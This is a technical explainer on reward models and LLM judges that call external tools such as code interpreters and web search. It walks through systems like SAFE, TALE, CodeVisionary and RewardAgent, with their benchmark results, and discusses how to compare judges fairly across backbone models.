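# Giving reward models and LLM judges external tools, and comparing them fairly across backbone models

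## What reward models and LLM judges do, and why some are given tools

Reward models and LLM judges score the output of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chat assistants and coding agents. Developers turned to them because human graders are slow, costly and often disagree, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly for open-ended writing. Most reward models and judges base their verdicts only on the text they are given. Some can first run code, search the web or inspect the software environment where another system has worked.

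A reward model is a model trained to score a response with a single number that reflects how good or how preferred the response is. An LLM judge is a language model, prompted or trained, that scores or ranks responses in text, usually with reasons. Both are built on an underlying language model, called the backbone. For example, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, can be trained into a reward model, or it can serve as a judge with different training or none at all.

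### Where the verdicts go

In training, the verdict serves as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model being trained writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the trained model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Verdicts are also useful after deployment, as in best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Another major use is evaluation, since a judge can compare two models on thousands of prompts overnight. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds the filtering of synthetic training data.

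A bad verdict does more damage in training than in best-of-N, where it spoils one answer. In training, the optimiser moves the model towards whatever scores well, even if the score is undeserved. Lambert treats this over-optimisation as a constant risk because the score is only a proxy for what people want.

Developers therefore check their judges against people. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents that make several tool calls in parallel, takes part of the training reward from an LLM judge. It compared that judge with human labels on 100 trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. With Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 as its backbone, the judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of quality verdicts, 83% of faithfulness verdicts and 81% of utility verdicts. With the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 89%, 76% and 78%.

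Such figures measure agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. Agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. On balanced pairs, where each response is equally likely to be the better one, guessing yields 50%. The trajectories in *ParaAgent* were "gold" ones, presumably selected for being good, so a judge that answered yes to everything might score well on them. The seven-point gap on faithfulness also reflects a difference of only seven trajectories.

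### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons. For a prompt x, an annotator sees two responses and marks a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l. The link from scores to choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, divide top and bottom by the winner's strength, and the probability becomes

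P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the weights under which the annotators' actual choices are most probable. That is the same as minimising, on average over all the pairs, the pairwise ranking loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the model scores the winner at 2.1 and the loser at 0.6, the difference is 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, so that the model prefers the wrong response, the difference is −1.5, the sigmoid is 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is σ − 1, which is −0.18 for the correctly ranked pair and −0.82 for the misranked one. The misranked pair therefore has about four and a half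 times as much effect on the weight update.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.1 and 100.6 would give the same loss of 0.20 as scores of 2.1 and 0.6, so a score of 2.1 means nothing on its own. The formula also has no term for whether a claim is true or a program runs. If annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, the loss goes down when the model scores that answer higher.

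Developers build a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (roughly, the last word fragment) into one number. Lambert notes that developers usually train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

### Judging in text

A prompted LLM judge needs a prompt containing instructions, the user's question and the responses, but not the extra layer. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. It instructs the model to compare two answers, give a short explanation, disregard the answers' order and length, and end with a fixed code showing whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie.

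A pointwise judge scores one response alone, a pairwise judge chooses between two, and a listwise judge picks the best of several. Random choice is right 25% of the time among four responses and 50% between two, so listwise and pairwise agreement rates are not directly comparable. Accuracy can also vary by format with the same backbone. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a code-running judge called TIR-Judge, also tested plain Qwen3-8B without tools. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, Qwen3-8B reached 79.2% pointwise and 87.0% pairwise. Ties may account for some of the gap. The paper's training rule, at least, counts a pointwise verdict as right only when the preferred response scores strictly higher, and a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 will tie often.

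Lambert thinks generative judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Results collected by Xu and colleagues suggest that this depends heavily on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the reward model Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% and a prompted Gemini-2.5-Flash, judging responses in pairs, scored 93.4%. On PPE Correctness, which uses mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers, the reward model scored 54.7%, not far above guessing, while the prompted judge scored 74.8%. The two systems have different backbones, both since superseded, so these results are weak evidence about reward models and judges in general. They do show that a system can score well on general preference and poorly on correctness.

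### Where reading fails

In the conference version of the same paper, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a user's request for a poem of at least 350 words on the beauty and uses of eucalyptus trees. A text-only judge outputs a count of 392 words and accepts the poem. A second judge writes one line of Python, `print(len(response.split()))`, which splits the text at the spaces and counts the pieces. The result is 321, so the poem misses the minimum by 29 words and fails.

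Xu and colleagues don't name the model behind either judge in that figure, so it is only an illustration. Their 2025 version includes an example that names both judges. The task is to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. Plain Qwen3-8B tried to count by reading. It counted one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, reached totals of 23 for the first response and 20 for the second, and chose the second because it said 20 was more than 23. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, which was trained from the same Qwen3-8B, ran a short script that counted 58 and 60. Both letters had enough, but the second was not all in capitals, and the judge chose the first. A larger or later backbone might well count better. TIR-Judge-Zero also had extra training as well as a Python interpreter, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the tool.

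Code can check only some of what a user asks for. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found LLM judges unreliable on complex instructions. They separate logic constraints from semantic ones. A program can check a logic constraint such as "at least 350 words". Whether a poem conveys the beauty of eucalyptus trees is a semantic constraint, which a person or a model has to judge, and Su and colleagues concede that two people, or two models, may reasonably disagree about such constraints.

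You et al. are concerned with cases where, unlike in the poem example, the judge needs information that isn't on the page. They write an ordinary judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the supplied context (such as a rubric or reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The verdict can depend only on x, C and what the backbone has learned. For example, an agent may write a plausible report that it has updated a database when the database is unchanged, and reading the report more carefully won't reveal the error. Or a medical answer may cite a dosage that contradicts the current prescribing information. More careful reading might catch that error if the backbone has learned the right dosage, but the judge can't confirm it from the page.

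A judge can check facts of this second sort by searching for them. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) describes a judge that scores reasoning about code. When the reasoning contains a checkable technical claim, such as how a standard library function behaves, the judge sends a search query and compares the claim with the results before giving a score from 1 to 10.

### Tools and tool traces

A tool is anything outside the model that it can call for evidence, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a live database. The router is the step that decides which tools, if any, a response needs. It may be a separate component or part of the judge's own reasoning. The scaffold is everything around the backbone except the tools, meaning the prompts, the fixed steps and the code that joins them.

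Xu and colleagues define the process for a judge with a Python interpreter I. At step k the judge J reads the prompt and responses together with everything so far, and produces a piece of reasoning r_k and a piece of code c_k. The interpreter runs the code and returns o_k = I(c_k). All three go onto the end of the record, which after k steps is

s_k = (r_1, c_1, o_1, …, r_k, c_k, o_k)

and the cycle repeats until the judge gives its verdict. This record of reasoning, calls and returned results is the tool trace. For the poem it has a single round. The reasoning passes the verse form and the topic and notes that the length needs code, the code counts, the interpreter returns 321, and the verdict is a fail. A reader can rerun that line, which is a real advantage over the bare assertion of 392 words. But a trace can also contain the wrong check, correctly executed.

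Reward models can have tools too. Themis, from 2024, calls them before it produces its score. You et al. use a broader term, Agent-as-a-Judge, for any evaluator that carries out explicit checks and uses the results. The term includes panels of models that criticise one another's verdicts without outside evidence. This report doesn't count those panels as tool-using judges, but it does count a judge that always runs the same test suite, even though that judge never chooses what to run.

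A neighbouring field uses similar vocabulary for judges that grade the tool calls of other systems. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave six LLM judges a user's request, a list of available tools and the sequence of calls that an agent had proposed. The judges scored the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and their coverage of the request, without calling any tools themselves. They ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to frontier systems of early 2026, and on hard requests with no reference answer, all six reached between 77% and 82% alignment with a rule-based scorer. Verma and colleagues attribute this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the tasks. The judges may also have lacked evidence that a tool could have supplied, but the study cannot test this because it included no tool-using judge.

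This report covers judges that call tools, whatever they grade, so it includes judges of that kind only when they call tools themselves. *AJ-Bench* (2026), for example, requires the judge to use tools in the agent's environment to find out what happened, which it contrasts with earlier tests where the judge assesses a recording of the agent's trajectory.

### What a better score proves

A judge with tools can outscore a judge without them for reasons other than the tools. In the 2025 results of Xu and colleagues, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, which can execute code and has a Qwen3-8B backbone, reached 75.7% on PPE Correctness in pairwise judging. RM-R1-Deepseek-Distill-7B, which reasons only in text, reached 66.9%. The Python interpreter might explain the 8.8-point gap, but so might the differences in backbone, training method and amount of training data (26,000 examples for TIR-Judge and about 73,000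 for RM-R1). To make at least one comparison fairer, Xu and colleagues rebuilt AgentRM, a rival tool-using system, on Qwen3.

The tool gain measures how much tools help a judge. It is the judge's agreement when it can use tools minus its agreement when it can't, with the backbone and everything else unchanged. Measuring it requires a text-only control, which is the same judge with the same backbone, data and training but with its tools switched off. Published comparisons often test a new judge against rivals that already have scores, and those rivals use whatever backbones their developers had available. If a tool-using judge on one backbone beats a text-only judge on another, the result doesn't show whether the tools, the backbone or something else caused the difference.

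## Choosing a tool for what has to be checked

A tool can help a judge only if it returns evidence on the point in doubt. A search engine can find out who sang a theme tune, which a Python interpreter can't, but the interpreter is better for adding up a bill. A response often contains both kinds of claim, so the judge has to choose a tool for each one. To check a claim about the state of a file, database or screen, the judge has to inspect the environment directly.

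### Sums and counts

A code interpreter suits any claim that can be checked from numbers or characters the judge already has. The judge writes a short script, and the interpreter returns a value or an error message. The interpreter computes exactly what the script specifies, so most of the remaining risk is that the script specifies the wrong thing. Splitting a text at its spaces, as in the eucalyptus example, counts "well-known" as one word, where a user might count two. A script that tests decimals for strict equality may mark a correct price as wrong, because computers store many decimals slightly rounded. In Python, for example, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false.

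Running cases doesn't prove a general rule, either. Suppose a response claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A script that tests n = 0 to 39 finds a prime each time, but the claim is false because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A longer loop would have found this counterexample, but no loop can test every n. The model has to identify that the claim needs a proof, and it also has to turn the user's question into the right calculation.

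### Program behaviour

Model-written code can have errors that are hard to spot by reading it. *CodeVisionary* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a C program that calls `sleep` without including the header file that declares it. A text-only judge gave the program 4 out of 4, but compiling it would have exposed the error. The text-only judge also missed a bug in a web page where a menu did nothing because its item was called "Option1" and the code checked for "option1".

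CodeVisionary is a judge for difficult programming tasks, with GPT-4o as its backbone. It first builds a working environment for the code in a container, which is an isolated space on a computer. Next it breaks the task into requirements, plans a check for each, and carries out the checks one at a time. Three copies of the model then read the resulting reports, argue over the score for up to four rounds, and average their final scores. The tools return different sorts of evidence:

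| Tool | What it returns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | Compiler errors, crashes, printed output | Inputs that the run didn't use; whether the output is what the user wanted |
| Linter, which inspects code without running it | Syntax errors, likely bugs, style faults | Whether the program does its job |
| Unit tests | A pass or fail for each chosen input | Inputs with no test; whether the expected outputs are right |
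| Screenshot | An image of the page and a second model's description of it | Whether the buttons work |
| Simulated clicks and typing | The page after the action | Actions that the judge didn't try |
| Web browsing | Pages about new languages and libraries | Whether the page is accurate and covers the right version |

CodeVisionary writes its own unit tests, so they need particular care. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the squares of the even numbers in a list. The test feeds it 1, 2, 3 and 4 and expects 4 and 16. A faulty function that drops zero, which is even, would pass. If the judge has misread the task, its expected output will be wrong and the test will fail a good program.

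Wang and colleagues compared the scores with those of human experts on 363 responses, using the Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. CodeVisionary averaged 0.301, while the best of three text-only methods, also running on GPT-4o, reached 0.084. The shared backbone makes this a fairer comparison than most, though CodeVisionary also had the planning stage and the panel of judges. When they switched off test execution alone, the correlation fell to 0.205. Without the linter and web browsing it was 0.249, and without screenshots and clicks it was 0.268. So execution seems to have been the most useful tool, at least for this judge.

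Even 0.301 is a weak correlation, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. The advantage also mostly disappeared on CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks, where CodeVisionary scored 0.644 and a text-only method scored 0.655, though CodeVisionary was ahead by 0.041 on rank correlation. A capable model can probably judge a few lines of Python by reading them. Even on the hard tasks, the most common single action was judging matters such as security and complexity without a tool, which happened 1.8 times per response, compared with 0.58 for running the program.

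### Facts: how SAFE works

For a claim about the world, the usual tool is a search engine or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. The best-known early design is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. *HalluLens* (2025), a test of how often models make things up, gives its original backbone as GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, with Google results supplied by a service called Serper. SAFE handles a long response in five steps:

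1. The model splits the response into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 1978" becomes "The Royal Liverpool Hospital opened in 1978".
3. It drops facts that have no bearing on the user's question.
4. For each remaining fact it writes a search query, reads the results, and searches again, for five queries in all.
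5. It rates the fact as supported or not supported by what it found.

Wei and colleagues combined the ratings into one score, F1@K. If S facts are supported and N are not, precision is P = S / (S + N). Recall is R = min(S / K, 1), where K is the number of supported facts a reader is assumed to want. The score is 2PR / (P + R). A response with 60 supported and 20 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.75. With K = 100, its recall is 0.6 and its score is 0.67, but with K = 50 the score rises to 0.86. K is the same for every question, regardless of how much there is to say.

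DailyAI, a news site, reported that SAFE agreed with 72% of human annotations. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reported that the comparison covered roughly 16,000 facts and that the word "superhuman" was disputed. The case for that word rested on a small sample of the disagreements between SAFE and the annotators. When the researchers rechecked these more thoroughly, they found SAFE was right in 76% of them. This is good evidence that SAFE beat those annotators, but little evidence of how it would compare with careful experts.

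*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) later tested SAFE against stricter labels, using the majority vote of three annotators with full internet access on 786 facts from generated biographies. SAFE agreed with the labels on 84.48% of facts. The rise from 72% doesn't mean that SAFE had improved, because the two figures rest on different labels. The paper also introduced BAFE, which searches Wikipedia first, falls back on Google, and sends only one query per fact. BAFE agreed with the labels on 89.31% of facts, about 38 more than SAFE. SAFE also took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. Many of SAFE's five searches returned duplicates, and the researchers suspect that the surplus text distracted the model.

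Replacing Google entirely with Wikipedia may reduce accuracy somewhat. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be more factual, used a SAFE-style evaluator with a Wikipedia retriever to save money. The evaluator's counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts, which matter more for finding errors, correlated at only 0.82.

SAFE makes some of its mistakes before it searches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE's splitter had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B. They found that about 57 of the facts (12.68%) were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that gold might fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted only the statement that the price could fall by that much. A search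 on the shortened claim can return good evidence about a claim the answer never made. The splitter also missed an average of 1.24 facts per response, typically links of cause or time between sentences.

Liu and colleagues add a repair step to VeriFact: three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B) flag incomplete and missing facts for rewriting. Together they caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones that people had marked. VeriFact also rates each fact as supported, contradicted or undecided, which seems an improvement on SAFE's two ratings, because a judge that treats a claim no page mentions like one a reliable page refutes will penalise true but obscure statements.

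To find what a response left out, a judge needs a list of what a good answer should contain, because searching for each fact in the response checks only what the response includes. Liu and colleagues built such lists from upvoted human answers on Reddit and from verified facts in four models' answers.

### Facts: how TALE searches again

SAFE checks every fact in a long text. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *TALE*, deal with short answers to factual questions and put the effort into the search. TALE stands for Tool-Augmented LLM Evaluation. Its first query comes from the question alone, without the answer under evaluation, so that the search doesn't start from the assumption that the answer is right. The loop then runs as follows:

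1. Serper returns the top three results for the query.
2. The model summarises them.
3. It reflects on whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or settles nothing, and notes what is missing.
4. It saves the query, summary and reflection in a running memory and uses them to write a more precise query.

After three rounds by default, the model reads everything it has gathered and returns true or false with an explanation. One answer in the tests named Félix Hernández, in 2012, as the last baseball pitcher to throw a perfect game. TALE's first search found Domingo Germán's perfect game of June 2023, so it rejected the answer as out of date. A text-only judge whose training data ended in 2022 would have had no record of Germán's game.

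The main backbones were GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini-1.5-pro and GPT-4o-mini (shortened to "GPT-4o" in the paper's tables), all since superseded. Badshah and colleagues used each model both to answer questions and to judge answers. They took 300 questions from each of several datasets, including AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguous, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. Three graduate researchers labelled the answers for these two datasets.

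The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement that chance would produce. If a judge matches people on 80% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. With GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers, the results were:

| Judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.381 | 0.375 |
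| No tool, majority of ten verdicts | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| One search, no loop | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| Full TALE loop | 0.914 | 0.701 |

The second row is a control that gives the judge more computation but no evidence. The extra computation helped, but less than one search did. The gain from one search to the full loop is harder to interpret, because the loop adds both more searches and more reasoning about them. The 0.914 is also the highest figure in the study's main comparison with the human labels. When the same judge assessed GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to HotpotQA, TALE reached only 0.557. The backbone also matters. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, as the judge, the figure for those answers fell to 0.328.

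Without tools, the judges mostly passed too many answers. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 81% of its own AmbigQA answers when it relied on memory and 64% when it used TALE. Performance fell in a fourth round of searching, probably because redundant text piled up. A three-round check cost about a fifth of a cent and took 27 seconds.

### Images

A judge may have to decide whether a table or chart supports a claim. *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, three tools for checking claims against figures in scientific papers. The first converts an image of a table into text and returns only the row or column the model requests. The second turns a chart into a list of labels and values. The third returns an enlarged crop of a region, which suits figures with many small panels.

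With the first two tools, the model only has to compare a few values with the claim instead of reading the figure itself. But a misread digit looks as reliable as a correct one, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such errors carry through to the verdict. The chart tool is also a stronger vision-language model, so part of any gain may come from using a better backbone. Cropping adds no interpretation, but the model still has to choose the right region and read it.

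Access to these tools did not always improve verdicts. Zhou and colleagues tested five open backbones on SciVer, a set of scientific claims, first with step-by-step reasoning alone and then with the tools and a prompt explaining them. With the tools, accuracy fell for four of the five, including Qwen3.5-9B (from 74.8% to 66.8%) and InternVL3.5-8B (from 67.4% to 60.0%), while Qwen3.5-4B stayed at 70.1%. On MuSciClaims, where the claims depend more on figures, three of the five improved, and Qwen3.5-4B gained almost 11 points.

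Training the models to use the tools improved their results. Qwen3.5-4B rose 11 points on SciVer, to 81.2%. But Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained and untrained versions with a written statement of the relevant evidence, without images or tools. The trained version still scored higher, at 71.7% against 60.3%. Training had evidently improved its reasoning as well as its use of tools, so not all of the rise on SciVer can be attributed to tools.

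### One answer, two tools

One of TALE's test questions asks which of two tennis players, Javier Frana and Sherwood Stewart, is older. Suppose a user also wants their combined age at the end of 2000, and a model replies:

"Sherwood Stewart was born in 1957 and Javier Frana in 1966. At the end of 2000 they were 43 and 34, which makes 79 together."

The reply contains a false date and a wrong sum. A judge could divide the work like this:

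| Claim | Tool | Evidence returned | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart's birth year is 1957 | Search | Several sources give 6 June 1946 | Contradicted |
| Frana's birth year is 1966 | Search | 25 December 1966 | Supported |
| 43 + 34 = 79 | Python: `print(43 + 34)` | 77 | Wrong |

The judge still has to recognize that Stewart's age depends on the date it has just rejected, and then run `print((2000 - 1946) + (2000 - 1966))`, which returns 88. A judge that checked only the addition would have passed a reply of 77, because 77 is the correct sum of the wrong ages.

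It must also be clear whether the judge is grading the final answer or each fact in the response. In TALE's own run on the original question, the response gave Stewart's birth year as 1957 but correctly concluded that he was older. TALE found the right year and mentioned the mistake, but returned "true" because it grades the final answer. SAFE would have rated the birth year as a separate fact.

### Why a search result is weaker evidence

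The 77 is more secure than the 1946. Anyone who runs `43 + 34` will get 77, today or next year, so the model only has to judge whether that was the right sum to run. To get from a web search to a verdict, the model must write a suitable query, choose among the results, and judge whether a page is about the right Sherwood Stewart, is reliable and current, and bears on the claim. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong verdict that cites a real source.

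TALE wrongly accepted 2022 as the answer to a question about when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before redevelopment. Its first search returned the correct date, 1978, but its second found that the redeveloped hospital had opened in 2022. Both results were accurate, and the model applied the wrong one. TALE also failed to resolve a conflict between sources about how many members the band Lush had, which arose partly because the line-up changed over time.

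Badshah and colleagues reviewed 100 cases, focusing on those where TALE and the human annotators disagreed. Only 8 of the 100 first queries and 13 of the 200 refined ones were clearly off-topic, so better queries alone would not have fixed most of the errors. TALE's final prompt also lets the judge fall back on the model's own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive. This is sensible, but it means that some verdicts rely on that knowledge instead of the search results.

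Search results also change, so without a saved copy, a rerun may produce a different verdict even with the same backbone and prompt. Liu and colleagues saved the complete web pages behind their benchmark so that others could repeat the checks on the same evidence.

Code execution can also mislead a judge if the model misinterprets the task before the code runs. A test with the wrong expected output is no better than a misread web page, but it is easier to audit because a reader can see the whole test and run it again.

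### When a fixed check is enough

If someone can write the entire requirement as a program before seeing the response, a judge is unnecessary. Such a program can check whether a file is valid JSON (a standard data format), whether a letter is all in capitals, or whether a numerical answer equals 88. A fixed check gives the same verdict each time and takes almost no compute. An LLM judge that writes a new script for each response can get the script wrong or fail to write one.

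Developers often evaluate generated code by running it against unit tests, but *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people first have to design thorough tests and set up an environment where the code will run. Where good tests already exist, their results should determine the verdict on whether the program works. Tests don't measure whether the code is readable or useful, and He and colleagues see LLM judges as a way to assess such qualities.

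A reference answer can also make the search unnecessary. Badshah and colleagues compared TALE with a simple formula that passes an answer if its word overlap with the reference exceeds a fixed threshold. On GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to HotpotQA, the formula reached a kappa of 0.755 with the human labels, while TALE's best backbone reached 0.557. The annotators used the same reference answers as their main guide, which favours the formula. On AmbigQA, where a question may have several good answers, TALE with GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the formula for all three sources of answers.

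Code can check only part of some requests, such as the one for the eucalyptus poem. For these, a fixed word-count check can first reject drafts that are too short, so a judge model needs to read only the drafts that pass.

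## Routing responses to tools and combining the results with a judgement

A judge with several tools needs a way to choose which ones to run on a response and a way to turn the results into a verdict. Developers can supply both with prompts and code around an existing model. This requires no training, so it also works with models whose weights they can't change. But the system may choose the wrong tool, and even good evidence may count for too much or too little in the verdict.

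### The Evaluation Agent

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added tools to existing pairwise judges. They wanted better verdicts on long factual answers, difficult code and mathematics, without making the judge worse at anything else. Their system, the Evaluation Agent, takes four steps:

1. A model reads each response and answers set questions about it. For the mathematics tool, the only question is whether the text contains mathematics or arithmetic worth checking carefully.
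2. Every tool that the answers call for runs once on that response. The choices are a fact checker based on SAFE, a code runner and a mathematics checker.
3. A final prompt presents the user's request, both responses and all the tool results. The model gives its reasons and picks the better response.
4. If no tool suits either response, the system skips steps 2 and 3 and returns the verdict of an ordinary judge, the baseline annotator.

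Sometimes a tool looks useful for only one of the two responses, for instance when one contains a program and the other only describes an approach. Findeis and colleagues treat this as a tie, and the system chooses at random, with equal probability, between returning the baseline verdict and continuing with the tools. The rule is simple, but rerunning the same pair can give a different verdict by chance. Running the tool on both responses would avoid this random choice, though it would require more tool calls and might return nothing useful for one of them.

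The code runner uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own unit tests and run them several times. Only its conclusion goes into the final prompt, so the deciding model has no evidence of whether the tests were good.

The design is rigid, and Findeis and colleagues say looser prototypes were too unreliable with the models of the time. They also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search directly, without the domain questions or the special prompts, and saw no notable improvement on any of four datasets. Current models may need less guidance.

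### Where the Evaluation Agent helped

One baseline was a short prompt that asks which response is better. Another was ArenaHard, a longer prompt that has GPT-4o write its own answer before comparing the two responses.

| Test pairs | Baseline judge | Backbone | Agreement, baseline | Agreement, Evaluation Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (competition programming) | Short prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
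| APPS | ArenaHard | GPT-4o | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | Short prompt | GPT-4o | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | ArenaHard | GPT-4o | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The gains on APPS are large partly because the baselines scored below chance. Each of the 310 pairs set a correct solution from the dataset against a failed attempt by GPT-4, and the baselines chose the correct one only 26% to 42% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured text written by a similar model. Adding tools raised ArenaHard's score by 34 points to 72%, but if the baseline gave a clear verdict on every pair, reversing all its verdicts would have scored 62% without tools. The gain therefore partly measures how badly style misled the baseline. Still, 72% is well above chance, and running the code evidently stopped the judge from preferring the wrong style.

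The ArenaHard comparison also changes more than the tools, because the agent uses its own final prompt instead of ArenaHard's. The agent returned to its baseline on only 0.2% of APPS pairs, so its own prompt produced nearly all of the verdicts behind the 72%.

The results were much weaker on a hard subset of GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems. Findeis and colleagues took the 116 problems that GPT-4o had got wrong and paired each reference answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. The agents reached about 56%, and ArenaHard beat every one of them. Two of the reference answers turned out to be wrong, which is too few to explain the result. The way they chose the problems may explain more of it. An agent with GPT-4o as its backbone had to check problems that GPT-4o had already failed, and a model that misreads a problem will probably write a script for the misread version. RewardMATH doesn't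 select its problems by GPT-4o's failures, and there the agent beat ArenaHard by almost five points. (It also beat every baseline on long factual answers, though ArenaHard only narrowly.)

Findeis and colleagues tested whether the tools did harm outside their intended datasets, using 1,554 pairs from the chat and safety parts of RewardBench. Agreement never fell by as much as two points, and it rose slightly for the agent built on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The agent returned to the baseline on 73.9% of these pairs, compared with 0.2% to 2.2% on the datasets the tools were meant for. So the router hardly ever missed a pair it should have sent to a tool, but it also sent 26.1% of the outside pairs to tools.

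Any loss must come from the 26.1% of pairs where the tools ran, because the baseline decided the rest. A loss of two points overall would mean nearly eight points on those pairs. The average loss is small because the system falls back to the baseline for the other pairs, and it would grow if the router sent more pairs to the tools.

Sending a response to the right tool can also make the judgement worse. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, the baselines with GPT-4-class backbones already scored above 97%, and the agent lowered agreement by up to nine points. The router correctly detected code in the responses, but it doesn't check whether the baseline can already judge them. A router could take that into account if developers first measured the baseline on each type of task. Findeis and colleagues similarly advise letting a tool run only on tasks where the developer is confident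 that it helps.

### Agentic Reward Modeling: adding the scores

The Evaluation Agent leaves it to a model to decide how much each tool result matters. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, use arithmetic instead. They add the scores from the tools to the score from an ordinary reward model:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y), summed over every i in A_x

Here x is the instruction, y is the response and r_RM is the reward model's score. Each a_i is the score from one verification agent, a model with a fixed procedure for checking one aspect of the response. The weights λ and w_i set how much each score counts, and A_x is the set of agents the router selects for x. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1.0.

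RewardAgent has a router that reads the instruction and a short description of each agent, but not the responses. Both responses therefore get the same checks. But the router can't choose checks based on what a response contains, such as a doubtful statistic in a reply to a casual question.

The factuality agent looks for claims on which the two responses differ, writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence and scores each response 0 or 1. This takes far fewer queries than checking every fact, as SAFE does. But the agent won't check a false claim that both responses make. This doesn't affect which response is better, but it is a serious problem if someone reads the score as a measure of accuracy.

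The instruction-following agent extracts the constraints that a program can check, such as length or format, and writes a Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The agent's score is the fraction of these constraints that the response meets.

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, a new set of 444 pairs that tests whether responses follow constraints. They averaged the results across the three sets of pairs. RewardAgent's reward model was ArmoRM, which has a Llama 3 8B backbone.

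| System | Backbone of router and agents | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | None | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o mini alone, as a judge | None | 45.9% |
| RewardAgent | Llama 3 8B, with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B for writing code | 63.2% |
| The same, with web search | The same | 62.5% |
| RewardAgent | GPT-4o mini | 72.5% |
| The same, with web search | GPT-4o mini | 70.3% |

RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini also beat DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model from early 2025, which averaged 69.1%. All of these backbones are now old.

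By default, RewardAgent's factuality agent answers its queries from what its backbone has learned. Switching to Google lowered the average score with both backbones, and Peng and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results may be the cause. The best-scoring version therefore brings in no outside evidence, so its factuality agent isn't a tool in the sense used here.

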